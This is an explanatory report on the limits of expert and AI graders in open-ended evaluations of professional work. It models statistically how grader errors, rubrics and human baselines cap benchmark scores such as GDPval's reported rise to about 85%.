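# Expert graders as the limit of open-ended evaluations of professional work

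## How experts grade open-ended professional work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring attempts. Many well-known benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI) consist of exam questions that can be marked with an answer key. More recently, researchers have tested language models on paid professional work, such as legal memos, spreadsheets, nursing care plans and slide decks. This work is open-ended, meaning that many different versions would be acceptable. No answer key lists them, so researchers hire people from the same profession to judge the results.

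In this report, the *deliverable* is the finished piece of work, and the *grader* is the person who judges it. Graders are professionals in the field unless the text says otherwise. Their verdicts now support prominent claims about how close models have come to human experts. As models match or pass the graders, it becomes harder to say what those verdicts can show.

### A task without an answer key

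Suppose a financial analyst at a wealth-management firm is asked to write two pages for clients on what stock and bond markets did last quarter and why, with one chart. Anyone can look up some of the facts, such as the return on a stock index, but most of what separates a good summary from a poor one cannot be checked this way. The analyst must choose which of a dozen events to lead with and decide how firmly to blame an interest-rate decision for a fall in bond prices. Two good analysts would write different summaries, and neither summary could be used as an answer key for grading the other.

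The AI researcher Jason Wei explains in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key makes checking any number of answers trivial, because someone has done the hard work in advance. Test cases do the same for computer code. Wei also says that everyone agrees on what good solutions are when a task is easy to check. The market summary lacks this property. Even its factual part is laborious to check, since verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

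*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert graders often weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance alongside correctness. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of junior investment bankers' work, says that a financial spreadsheet or slide deck "can be suboptimal in countless ways".

### Three grading formats

Graders can compare the market summary with one that a professional wrote for the same request, called the *human baseline*. In a *blind pairwise comparison*, the grader sees the task and the two unlabeled deliverables, then picks the better one or calls a tie. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, is a prominent evaluation that uses this method.

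The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's deliverable, and it depends heavily on how ties are counted. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, its win rate is 40% counting only wins, 60% counting ties as wins, and 50% counting each tie as half a win. All three conventions are legitimate but easy to confuse. The research group Epoch AI charts GDPval results by wins alone by default, with an option to include ties, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, counts a tie as a success.

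A grader can also work without a baseline by using a *rubric*, a list of criteria that experts write for the task, usually with points attached. HealthBench, for example, grades answers about health against physicians' criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, each criterion tests a single point that is true or false of the answer. Each has a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, so an answer can lose points for a serious error. An independent expert then marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree".

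Lau and colleagues use only positive weights: 1 for a criterion that is nice to have, 3 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. A deliverable's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes, divided by the total weight of all criteria. A toy rubric for the market summary might give 10 points for the correct index return, 5 for a defensible explanation of the fall in bonds, 3 for a warning about risk and 1 for labelled axes on the chart. A summary that passes only the first two criteria scores 15 out of 19, or 79%. Real rubrics are much longer, with an average of 150 criteria per task in Lau and colleagues' work.

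Experts do not have to write every criterion from scratch. For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract standards from 1,723 documents that finance professionals had produced in their jobs. Most builders of professional benchmarks, however, have kept language models out of rubric writing, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). The survey cites evidence that scores are too high when the same model writes the rubric and applies it.

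The remaining format uses neither a human baseline nor a rubric. The grader sees two models' deliverables for the same task and chooses the better one. Evaluators commonly convert many such choices, across many pairs of models, into Elo ratings, which rank the models. On the conventional Elo scale, a model rated d points above another is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models on GDPval tasks this way and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the runner-up has 1857. On the conventional scale, Claude Opus 5.5 would be expected to win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and just over half of those with the runner-up. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show how any model compares with a human professional.

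### Agreement between graders, and AI judges

Two graders often disagree about the same deliverable. *Inter-rater agreement* measures how often they give the same verdict, and published studies calculate it in several ways. Patwardhan and colleagues code a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the distance between them, so a tie and a preference for either side score 0.5. Their graders averaged 71% agreement. Two graders who picked the model or the human at random with equal probability, and never declared a tie, would average 50%.

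*Cohen's kappa* corrects for such luck by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two graders each pass 80% of criteria at random, they will agree 68% of the time, so a raw agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. The bankers who worked with Lau and colleagues gave the same pass or fail verdict 84.6% of the time, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.82. People seem to agree more readily on a narrow criterion than on which of two whole documents is better, though the tasks and formulas differ too much for a direct comparison.

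Expert graders can agree and still be wrong, since those who share a training may share its blind spots. Some projects also select for agreement. Wang and colleagues require a kappa of at least 0.75 and revise or delete criteria that fall short. This makes scoring more reliable but could remove criteria for subtle merits on which competent people differ.

Experts are slow and expensive. In GDPval, one comparison took over an hour on average. Many studies therefore use an *AI judge*, a language model in place of the human grader. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the company's own AI judge as a system trained to estimate how human experts would judge a deliverable. By the half-credit formula, it agreed with experts 66% of the time. The makers of such a judge count every disagreement with the experts as an error, even if the experts were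 wrong.

### Where a score can stop

In a typical comparison study, professionals write the tasks, produce the baseline work and judge the results. If successive models improve until their scores level off near those of experts, the models may have stopped improving, or they may still be improving in ways the study cannot measure.

A model's score is easier to interpret when it is far below the experts'. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test with 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, human experts solved more than 90% and the best of six models about half. Much higher scores were possible, so the gap most plausibly reflects weaknesses in the models. Wang and colleagues' results are more ambiguous. Professionals' own deliverables averaged 73.7 points out of 100 and three AI systems between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. AI judges graded the work using rubrics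 drawn from documents by people in the same occupations. The systems may have been slightly worse than the professionals, or they may have been as good or better in ways the rubrics did not cover.

Three separate limits can produce a plateau of this kind.

The *baseline limit* applies when graders compare a model's work with a professional's. When the model always wins, its score does not measure how much better its work is. If one model's market summaries are always slightly clearer than the analyst's and another's are the best the grader has ever read, both models have a win rate of 100%.

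Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as having no upper limit, because researchers could replace the human baseline with the work of increasingly strong models. This addresses the limit of a human baseline well, and comparing two models directly works on the same principle. But the same professional still has to choose between the two deliverables, and both may be better than anything she could write.

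The *rubric limit* is that a rubric gives no credit for merits its writers did not think of and cannot score work above full marks. For example, a market summary might point out that two funds popular with the firm's clients hold largely the same bonds, so clients who own both are less diversified than they think. If no criterion mentions overlapping funds, the summary gets no credit for this insight.

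Wang and colleagues' method shows how a sensible design choice can tighten this limit. To filter out individual authors' quirks, they keep a standard only if it appears in at least 60% of the professional documents they analyse for a role. This rule would also remove a practice that only the best tenth of analysts follow. They also exclude criteria such as "the analysis is deep and thorough", because two graders could not apply them consistently. An equity research report can therefore earn points for listing standard risk measures such as volatility, while an original thesis about the company may match no criterion.

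A grader's *recognition limit* is the level of quality above which they can no longer tell better work from good work. Suppose one summary blames the fall in bond prices on the central bank, as most newspapers did, and another correctly traces it to a change in pension rules. A grader who has never heard of the rule change may rate the two equally.

A stronger baseline does not raise the limit on what graders can recognize. A longer rubric helps only if somebody already knows what to add, because professionals cannot write a criterion for a merit they would not recognize. The limit need not be sharp. A grader may be reliable when checking arithmetic but much less reliable when judging causes, and researchers can use formal models of grading to calculate how such errors affect a score.

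### Two rival expectations

How soon graders reach the recognition limit is disputed. One view holds that judging is easier than producing, so experts can recognize good work they could not have made. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended this view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Buyers compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers assess staff in a fraction of the time the work takes.

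Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees picked the better papers.

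Leike also cites mathematics, where most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but hard to find. But mathematicians defined this class of problems by quick checking, and the open question is whether a market summary resembles them. Several of his everyday examples also include a signal that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a scoreboard or a battery that runs flat.

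He acknowledges exceptions. Shoppers cannot tell a good nutritional supplement from a useless one without a laboratory, and work designed to deceive may be much harder to assess than honest work. He leaves open how much easier judging remains when the judge gets no feedback from the real world, as is usual when grading a memo.

The expectation has a stronger form than these analogies suggest, because a good deliverable can include an explanation of its reasoning, and following an argument is easier than finding it. The grader who had never heard of the pension rule might be persuaded by a summary that cites the rule, gives the date and shows that prices moved that morning.

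The opposing view is that experts judge by their own habits and so miss, or even penalize, work that goes beyond those habits. The psychologist David Dunning calls this the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", because people must judge the knowledge of others with gaps in their own. He argues that they often fail to recognize high competence or genius around them. An analyst grading an unexpected explanation, for example, has only her own knowledge to decide whether the author knows something she does not or has made a mistake. If she calls a tie, better work gains nothing, and if she marks the explanation as an error, a model's score can fall as its work improves.

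Leike's view predicts that graders should keep preferring the better deliverable for some distance past their own level, while Dunning's predicts that their preferences should flatten or turn against it. More verdicts from similar experts cannot settle which view is right, because those experts would share any blind spot. Settling it requires an *outcome check*, a test of quality that does not rest on a grader's opinion, such as a verified proof, a measured result or a later event.

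*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes one such check for web design. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which does better. Experts who tried to predict the results were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of 50 cases right. The experts tended to agree with each other, and with AI models, about which version should win. This is evidence against trusting consensus, but it only partly illustrates the recognition limit, because the experts had to forecast how strangers would behave, and the look of a page may not contain the answer. An analyst who grades a market summary has more of the relevant evidence in the summary itself.

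## What a grader's own limits do to a score, in theory

Graders can misjudge work at random, miss differences between very good deliverables, or give lower scores to what is unfamiliar to them. A small mathematical model shows how each kind of mistake would change a win rate.

### A grader who makes only random errors

Suppose a grader compares an AI model's market summary with an analyst's. Let q_M be the true quality of the model's summary and q_H that of the analyst's. The grader perceives each with some random error, perhaps because she skims a paragraph or likes a chart. The two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. She picks whichever summary seems better and never calls a tie.

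The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ√2. She therefore prefers the AI model's summary with probability

Φ((q_M − q_H) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced this way of analyzing comparisons in 1927.

Let q_H = 0 and σ = 1, so that one unit of quality is about the size of a typical error. A model of quality 0 then wins 50% of comparisons, a model of quality 1 wins 76%, and a model of quality 2 wins 92%. Random error alone sets no fixed limit, because the win rate keeps approaching 100% as the gap grows. But the baseline limit still makes strong models hard to separate, since the win rate rises only from 98.3% at quality 3 to 99.8% at quality 4. In 200 comparisons, the weaker of these two models would lose about three and the stronger would lose one or none.

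This result assumes that σ is the same for all work. If graders become less certain as work becomes more sophisticated, the win rate can level off even without a recognition limit. For example, if the error on the AI model's summary has a standard deviation equal to the summary's quality, the win rate never passes 84%.

### A recognition limit and a penalty for unfamiliar work

Now suppose the grader has a recognition limit c, above which all work looks equally good to her. With c = 1, every model at or above quality 1 wins about 76% of comparisons. With c = 2, the win rate levels off at 92% instead, because the limit is further above the baseline. If the analyst's summary is at the grader's limit, every better summary wins 50% of the time. Readers could easily take that score to mean that the AI model is only as good as the analyst.

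A grader may also mark down work because it is unfamiliar. If she subtracts 1.5 from a summary of quality 2 because it contains an explanation she has never seen, she perceives its quality as 0.5, and its win rate falls from about 92% to 64%. A fixed penalty delays the rise in win rate but doesn't stop it, since a model of quality 3 with the same penalty wins 86% of the time. But the penalty may grow with quality if better work departs further from what the grader knows. In the table, the growing penalty is 1.5 for each unit of quality above 1.

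| True quality of the model's work | Win rate with random error only | Win rate with a recognition limit of 1 | Win rate with a growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% | 64% |
| 3 | 98% | 76% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 76% | 36% |

A researcher who knew the true quality of a series of models could tell these cases apart by seeing whether the win rate kept rising, leveled off or fell as quality improved. Learning the true quality requires an outcome check.

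Comparing strong models directly gives a clearer signal. If graders compared a model of quality 3 with one of quality 2, they would prefer the better one 76% of the time with random error only, 50% with the recognition limit and 36% with the growing penalty. If graders can call ties, a recognition limit should also produce many ties between models that an outcome check can tell apart.

A plateau could still have more than one explanation. If the penalty grew by exactly 1 for each unit of quality, perceived quality would stay at 1 and the win rates would be the same as with a recognition limit. The graders' written reasons might help distinguish the two. A grader who cannot see a difference should say that both summaries are good, while one who dislikes unfamiliar work may list errors in a summary that has none.

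Evaluators who suspect that graders penalize unfamiliar work can't just add points for unfamiliarity, because much unfamiliar work is bad. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI judges that favor long answers. In one collection of summaries, people also tended to rate the longer ones higher for quality, and correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The correction helped only where length was unrelated to quality.

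### What agreement and panels can show

Studies often report agreement between graders as a sign that their verdicts are reliable. Suppose two graders each independently pick the better deliverable with probability p. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree 68% of the time if each is right 80% of the time, and 82% if each is right 90% of the time.

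By this formula, the 71% agreement in GDPval would correspond to graders who are right about 82% of the time. It would equally fit graders who are right 18% of the time, since people who are reliably wrong agree just as often. The calculation also ignores ties and assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. If half the comparisons are obvious and the graders guess on the rest, they are right 75% of the time and agree 75% of the time, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85%.

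Evaluators can reduce independent errors by taking a majority vote. If each grader is right with probability p, the majority of three graders is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 90% if each grader is right 80% of the time, and with five such graders it rises to 94%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, the majority of three graders who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35% of the time.

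A panel of graders cannot cancel out errors that all its members share. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons the better deliverable follows a new rule, and every grader mistakes this for an error. In the other 80%, each grader is independently right 90% of the time. Overall, a single grader is then right 72% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a very large panel only 80%. Yet two graders agree 86% of the time, which would imply 92% accuracy if their errors were independent.

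AI judges show both effects. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found that scores varied about 13 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of the same judge, so rerunning one judge removes little of the error and adding different judges removes more. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), however, combining seven judges barely improved on the best one. AUC, the probability that a scoring system ranks a randomly chosen preferred item above a randomly chosen rejected one, rose from 0.722 to 0.726 on one task and from 0.779 to 0.784 on another. All seven judges used the same scoring template, so they may have missed the same things.

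### Whether checking is easier than producing

How far a grader's recognition limit lies above her own ability depends on how much easier it is to check good work than to produce it. The belief that checking is easier is often shortened to "verification is easier than generation", and the online essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes a strong form of it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

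Computer science offers a precise analogy. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair of people. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Leike cites the belief that the two classes differ. Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a proof would be a landmark in mathematics. The question was still open in early December 2026.

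A proof that producing and checking differ in difficulty would not apply to work that has no quick check. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that producing an answer can even be easier than checking one. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check someone else's answer by comparing the two. If there are many right answers, producing one becomes easier, but the checker must judge whatever answer she receives. For example, someone asked to draw two networks with different structures can just give one of them an extra link, but deciding whether another person's two large networks differ may be much harder. Professional work also has many acceptable versions, so experts may find it easier to write a sound memo than to judge an unusual one.

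*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Checking can take less computation, and people can recognize things they can't recall. A person may pick out a name from a list that she could not have remembered unaided, but only if she has come across the name before. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, makes a similar distinction. A Sudoku solution is quick to check even for someone who could not find it, while checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A grader who has never heard of the change in pension rules has neither advantage when checking an answer that depends on it.

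A judge who lacks knowledge can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), AI judges chose between answers written with and without user feedback. They preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on requests where they could have improved the weaker answer themselves, and 72.2% of the time where they could not. The second figure is lower but still well above chance, which looks more like a gradual decline in accuracy than a sharp limit on what judges can recognize.

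Checking is clearly easier than doing the work for formal proofs and for code with thorough tests. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out, but this usually takes far less work than finding the proof. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which engineers take years to build but any layperson can try out. Without tests, following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing it.

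Some evidence also comes from mathematics without formal proofs. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models checked each step of their own solutions to open-ended problems. They judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. A model that approved everything would have scored the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some of their own mistakes. But human annotators decided which steps were correct, so the study cannot show whether checking stays easier than solving on problems beyond the annotators' ability.

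A strategy memo has no proof to check or tests to run. Similarly, a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that it is hard to verify which refrigerator best serves a buyer's long-term values, but that this is not a formal problem and so does not belong to NP or any other complexity class.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a looser classification that includes tasks whose right answer depends on information missing from the request. For example, a biopsy or a year of follow-up might settle a diagnosis, but a doctor grading the written case has neither. A strategy memo may be even harder to grade, because nobody sees how the company would have done with different advice.

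Supporters of the claim can reply that a grader needs only a rough judgment. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that even in creative work, producing requires searching a vast range of possibilities and judging does not. Its argument allows for mistakes, since choosing the outputs that a judge rates highest raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any one of them is good. In the model of perception, such a judge would be a grader with a large σ and no recognition limit.

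Graders can also get help from language models. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people often miss bugs in code but can much more easily confirm a bug that a model points out. This works well for showing that a deliverable has a flaw, but confirming that it has none is much harder, since the grader would have to look everywhere. A client who cannot follow a memo can ask for a clearer one, while a benchmark grader usually has to score the memo as it stands. If she marks down everything she cannot verify, she will penalize some excellent work.

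Experts who write a rubric lose much of the advantage that checking work has over producing it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging an answer from listing in advance what would count as acceptable, which is itself a form of production. An expert who would value the warning about overlapping funds in a summary may never think of it while writing the criteria. Rubric scores can therefore stop rising with quality well before the work becomes too good for the expert to recognize further improvement.

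### How much statistical correction can help

Researchers can try to measure a judge's errors and correct for them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this has limited benefits when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

In their setup, each of the model's answers is either right or wrong, and an expensive *ground-truth label* records which. The judge's verdicts are cheap but sometimes mistaken. The researcher wants to estimate b, the share of the model's answers that are right. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate over a large set of answers and corrects it using a small set that also has ground-truth labels. Suppose a judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers, and its pass rate is 6 percentage points too high on another 100 answers with ground-truth labels. The corrected estimate is 79%. The method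 is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average, but a correction based on 100 labels is imprecise.

The possible savings depend on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method of this kind can make n ground-truth labels worth more than n / (1 − ρ²) labels. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than b. In that case, the judge can save at most half the ground-truth labels, however many verdicts it gives.

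Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 ground-truth labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as 180 labels alone. If the judge instead passes 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, the 100 labels are equivalent to only about 125. A judge with the same 90% accuracy is more useful for a weaker model. If the model is right half the time and the judge's errors are evenly split between passing wrong answers and rejecting right ones, the 100 labels are equivalent to 278.

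Experiments by Dorner and colleagues on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers fit the theory. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges evaluated a much weaker model.

A weak judge can reverse a ranking if its scores are not corrected. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and its answers become the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, the key marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so model A scores 95 and model B, the better one, scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when the questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. They also show that a judge with 85% agreement can bias a model's score by up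 to 15 percentage points in either direction. Without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

The theorem applies only to correction methods that are unbiased and do not model how the judge's errors depend on the question. A later version by Dorner and colleagues specifies that the labeled answers must be a random sample, which excludes methods that choose the most informative cases as they go. The main result covers right-or-wrong verdicts, though a similar limit applies to prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities. The limit loosens if the judge is better than the model. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label could be as useful as up to four labels without a judge.

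Some methods make more use of what researchers know about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares prediction-powered inference with corrections based on such rates. If a judge passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, a pass rate of 78% implies that 80% of the work is good. But the correction works only if those rates also hold for the model being evaluated. Suppose 80% of a new model's work is good, but the judge passes only 70% of that good work because it is unfamiliar. The pass rate drops to 62%, and the old correction would imply that only 53% of the work is good.

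Weaker judges can still provide useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used pairwise verdicts from earlier models to predict the performance of 16 newer ones. These verdicts gave more accurate predictions than absolute scores did, and it made little difference which of three strong earlier models served as the judge.

The theorem's implications for human graders depend on the source of the ground truth, which in many evaluations is expert verdicts. In those evaluations, under the theorem's conditions, an AI judge can at most halve the number of expert verdicts that the evaluators need, and the corrected score still includes the experts' mistakes.

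If the ground truth comes from an outcome check, the experts take the place of the judge. Dorner and colleagues say their results apply to any biased evaluator, including crowdworkers and their majority votes. Suppose a hospital knows the eventual outcome for 50 of a model's diagnoses and has expert verdicts on thousands more. If the experts are no more accurate than the model, adding their verdicts can estimate the model's accuracy at most as precisely as 100 known outcomes would.

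Dorner and colleagues assume a judge that is less accurate than the model, but their theorem does not show that experts are less accurate than strong models. They focus on tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform. If checking a diagnosis is much easier than making one, experts may still judge more accurately than the model diagnoses. If the hospital had no outcomes, it could not measure the experts' bias, and no statistical method could remove that bias without further assumptions.

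## Blind comparison with professionals' own work

GDPval is useful for studying how grading errors affect a published score because OpenAI has documented how the graders worked, why they preferred one deliverable to another and how often they agreed. The best score, counting ties as successes, rose from about 48% to about 85% in seven months. Much of that rise probably reflects better work by the models, but imperfect graders might also give a score close to 85% to a model that beat the professionals on every task.

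### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within these sectors they picked the occupations with the highest total pay, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges.

Professionals in these occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. They drew on their own work and supplied both the request and a finished deliverable, which became the human baseline. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs a PDF guide that shows colleagues how to book stays for incoming members. The task comes with a list of steps and a file of screenshots. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks as an open set, and the 2025 results come from it.

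Reviewers from the same occupation checked that another professional could complete each task with the information provided. The professional's own work probably still has a small advantage, since the person who produced it also wrote the request and knew exactly what they wanted.

Other professionals graded the work. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three graders compared each one with the professional's, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

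On average, graders took 109 minutes to grade a task the first time they saw it, while professionals took 404 minutes to do the work, almost four times as long. This fits Leike's view that judging work is easier than doing it, but the gap is much smaller than the roughly eightyfold gap in his example of peer review.

The comparisons were only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from filenames but did not change the deliverables' style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude models often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognized AI work could have marked it down or up depending on their opinion of AI, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

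### Why graders preferred the professionals' work

When graders preferred the human baseline, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often failed to provide promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format.

For the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues also used a language model to sort the graders' explanations by type of fault. ICLR is a machine-learning conference. About 2% of GPT-5's samples had factual errors, 5% lacked required content and 5% had broken formatting. Noticing a missing section takes no special insight, so the graders could probably recognize faults like these easily.

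However, such faults explain only a minority of the losses. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52% of comparisons, but these faults account for only about 15% of its samples. The other losses must come from milder complaints or from reasons too vague to classify, and graders are more likely to disagree about those.

Presentation clearly affected win rates. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work more rigorously, mainly by converting files to images and looking for layout problems, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) points out that models such as Claude Opus 4.1 lagged far behind professionals on plain text, where formatting can't help. But plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so formatting may not fully explain the gap.

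Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other professionals to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The reviewers judged the model's work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3% of their ratings and bad in another 26%. In roughly half, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and judged the model's work better.

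Second graders can also be wrong, so the 23% of GPT-5's losses that they reversed were not necessarily mistakes. By the half-credit formula, graders agreed 70.8% of the time, so leaving ties aside, they disagreed on about 29% of comparisons. On average, the first grader preferred the human baseline in half of those disagreements, or 14.6% of all comparisons. GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so ordinary disagreement would lead second graders to reverse 14.6/61, or 24%, of its losses, which is almost exactly the observed 23%.

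The share of genuine mistakes may be much lower. In the simplest model of grading, 70.8% agreement means graders are right 82% of the time. GPT-5's win rate of 39% would imply that its work was truly better on about 33% of tasks. Graders would have wrongly preferred the professional on 18% of those tasks, which is 6% of all comparisons and about 10% of GPT-5's losses.

In the regrading, the second graders could tell from the wording of the options that a colleague had preferred the human baseline, and they could not call a tie. Both flaws probably made them less likely to reverse a verdict.

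### From 48% to 85%

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. In an update for ICLR 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top result at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra later in the year included no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. OpenAI is still interested in such measures, since Newsroom America reports that the company's economists linked benchmark gains to faster growth in business use in December 2026.

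All of these scores count ties as successes, which can hide large differences in how often models win. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, separate wins from ties for two of the results from early 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) and the standard GPT-5.2 scored 71% (50% wins and 21% ties), so a 10-point difference in wins became a 3-point difference in scores.

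Counting ties as wins also makes 50% too low a mark for parity, although the ICLR update describes it as the parity line. If graders compared the work of two equally good professionals and called a tie 20% of the time, each professional would win 40% of the comparisons and tie 20%, for a score of 60%.

The tasks may also have become easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future. A model with web access can now look up what happened, which the professional who wrote the baseline could not do.

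Some recent scores suggest that GDPval is losing its ability to distinguish between strong models. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 Pro for harder questions and more accurate work, and it beats GPT-5.5 on several tests with answer keys. It scores 90.1% against 84.4% on BrowseComp, which tests web research, and 39.6% against 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. On GDPval, it scores 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5.5's 84.9%. GPT-5.4 Pro also scores below GPT-5.4 on GDPval.

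The two Pro models show a similar pattern. OpenAI says early testers found GPT-5.5 Pro's answers significantly more accurate, useful and well structured than GPT-5.4 Pro's, yet its GDPval score is only 0.3 points higher. Either a baseline limit or chance would produce this pattern, since 2.6 points on 220 tasks is only about six tasks. OpenAI also selected the testers, so they are hardly neutral. The Pro models may also be better at mathematics and research but no better at office documents.

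### What an 85% win rate could mean

If graders have an 82% chance of being right on each comparison, a model whose work is better on every task will win only about 82% of single verdicts. GPT-5.5's 84.9% would then already be at that limit.

The ceiling is not that firm, however, because graders' accuracy depends on what they compare. If they were wrong 18% of the time whatever they compared, a model that was worse on every task would still win 18% of comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so, ignoring ties, graders must have been right about its work at least 87.5% of the time, presumably because its faults were obvious. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that agreement was highest for the weakest models.

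Graders may become more accurate again when a model is far better than the baseline. But they notice a missing spreadsheet more easily than an unusually good choice of method, so their accuracy may not rise as much as it does when the model is far worse.

Knowing how often graders agree on the newest models' work would help show how much further scores could rise. Suppose a model wins 85% of comparisons and there are no ties. The 15% it loses could all be grading errors or all be tasks on which the professional did better. The table shows what each level of grader accuracy would imply, assuming that graders make independent errors and find all tasks equally hard to grade.

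| How often graders are right | How often two graders agree | Share of tasks on which the model's work is truly better |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 94% |
| 95% | 91% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 85% |

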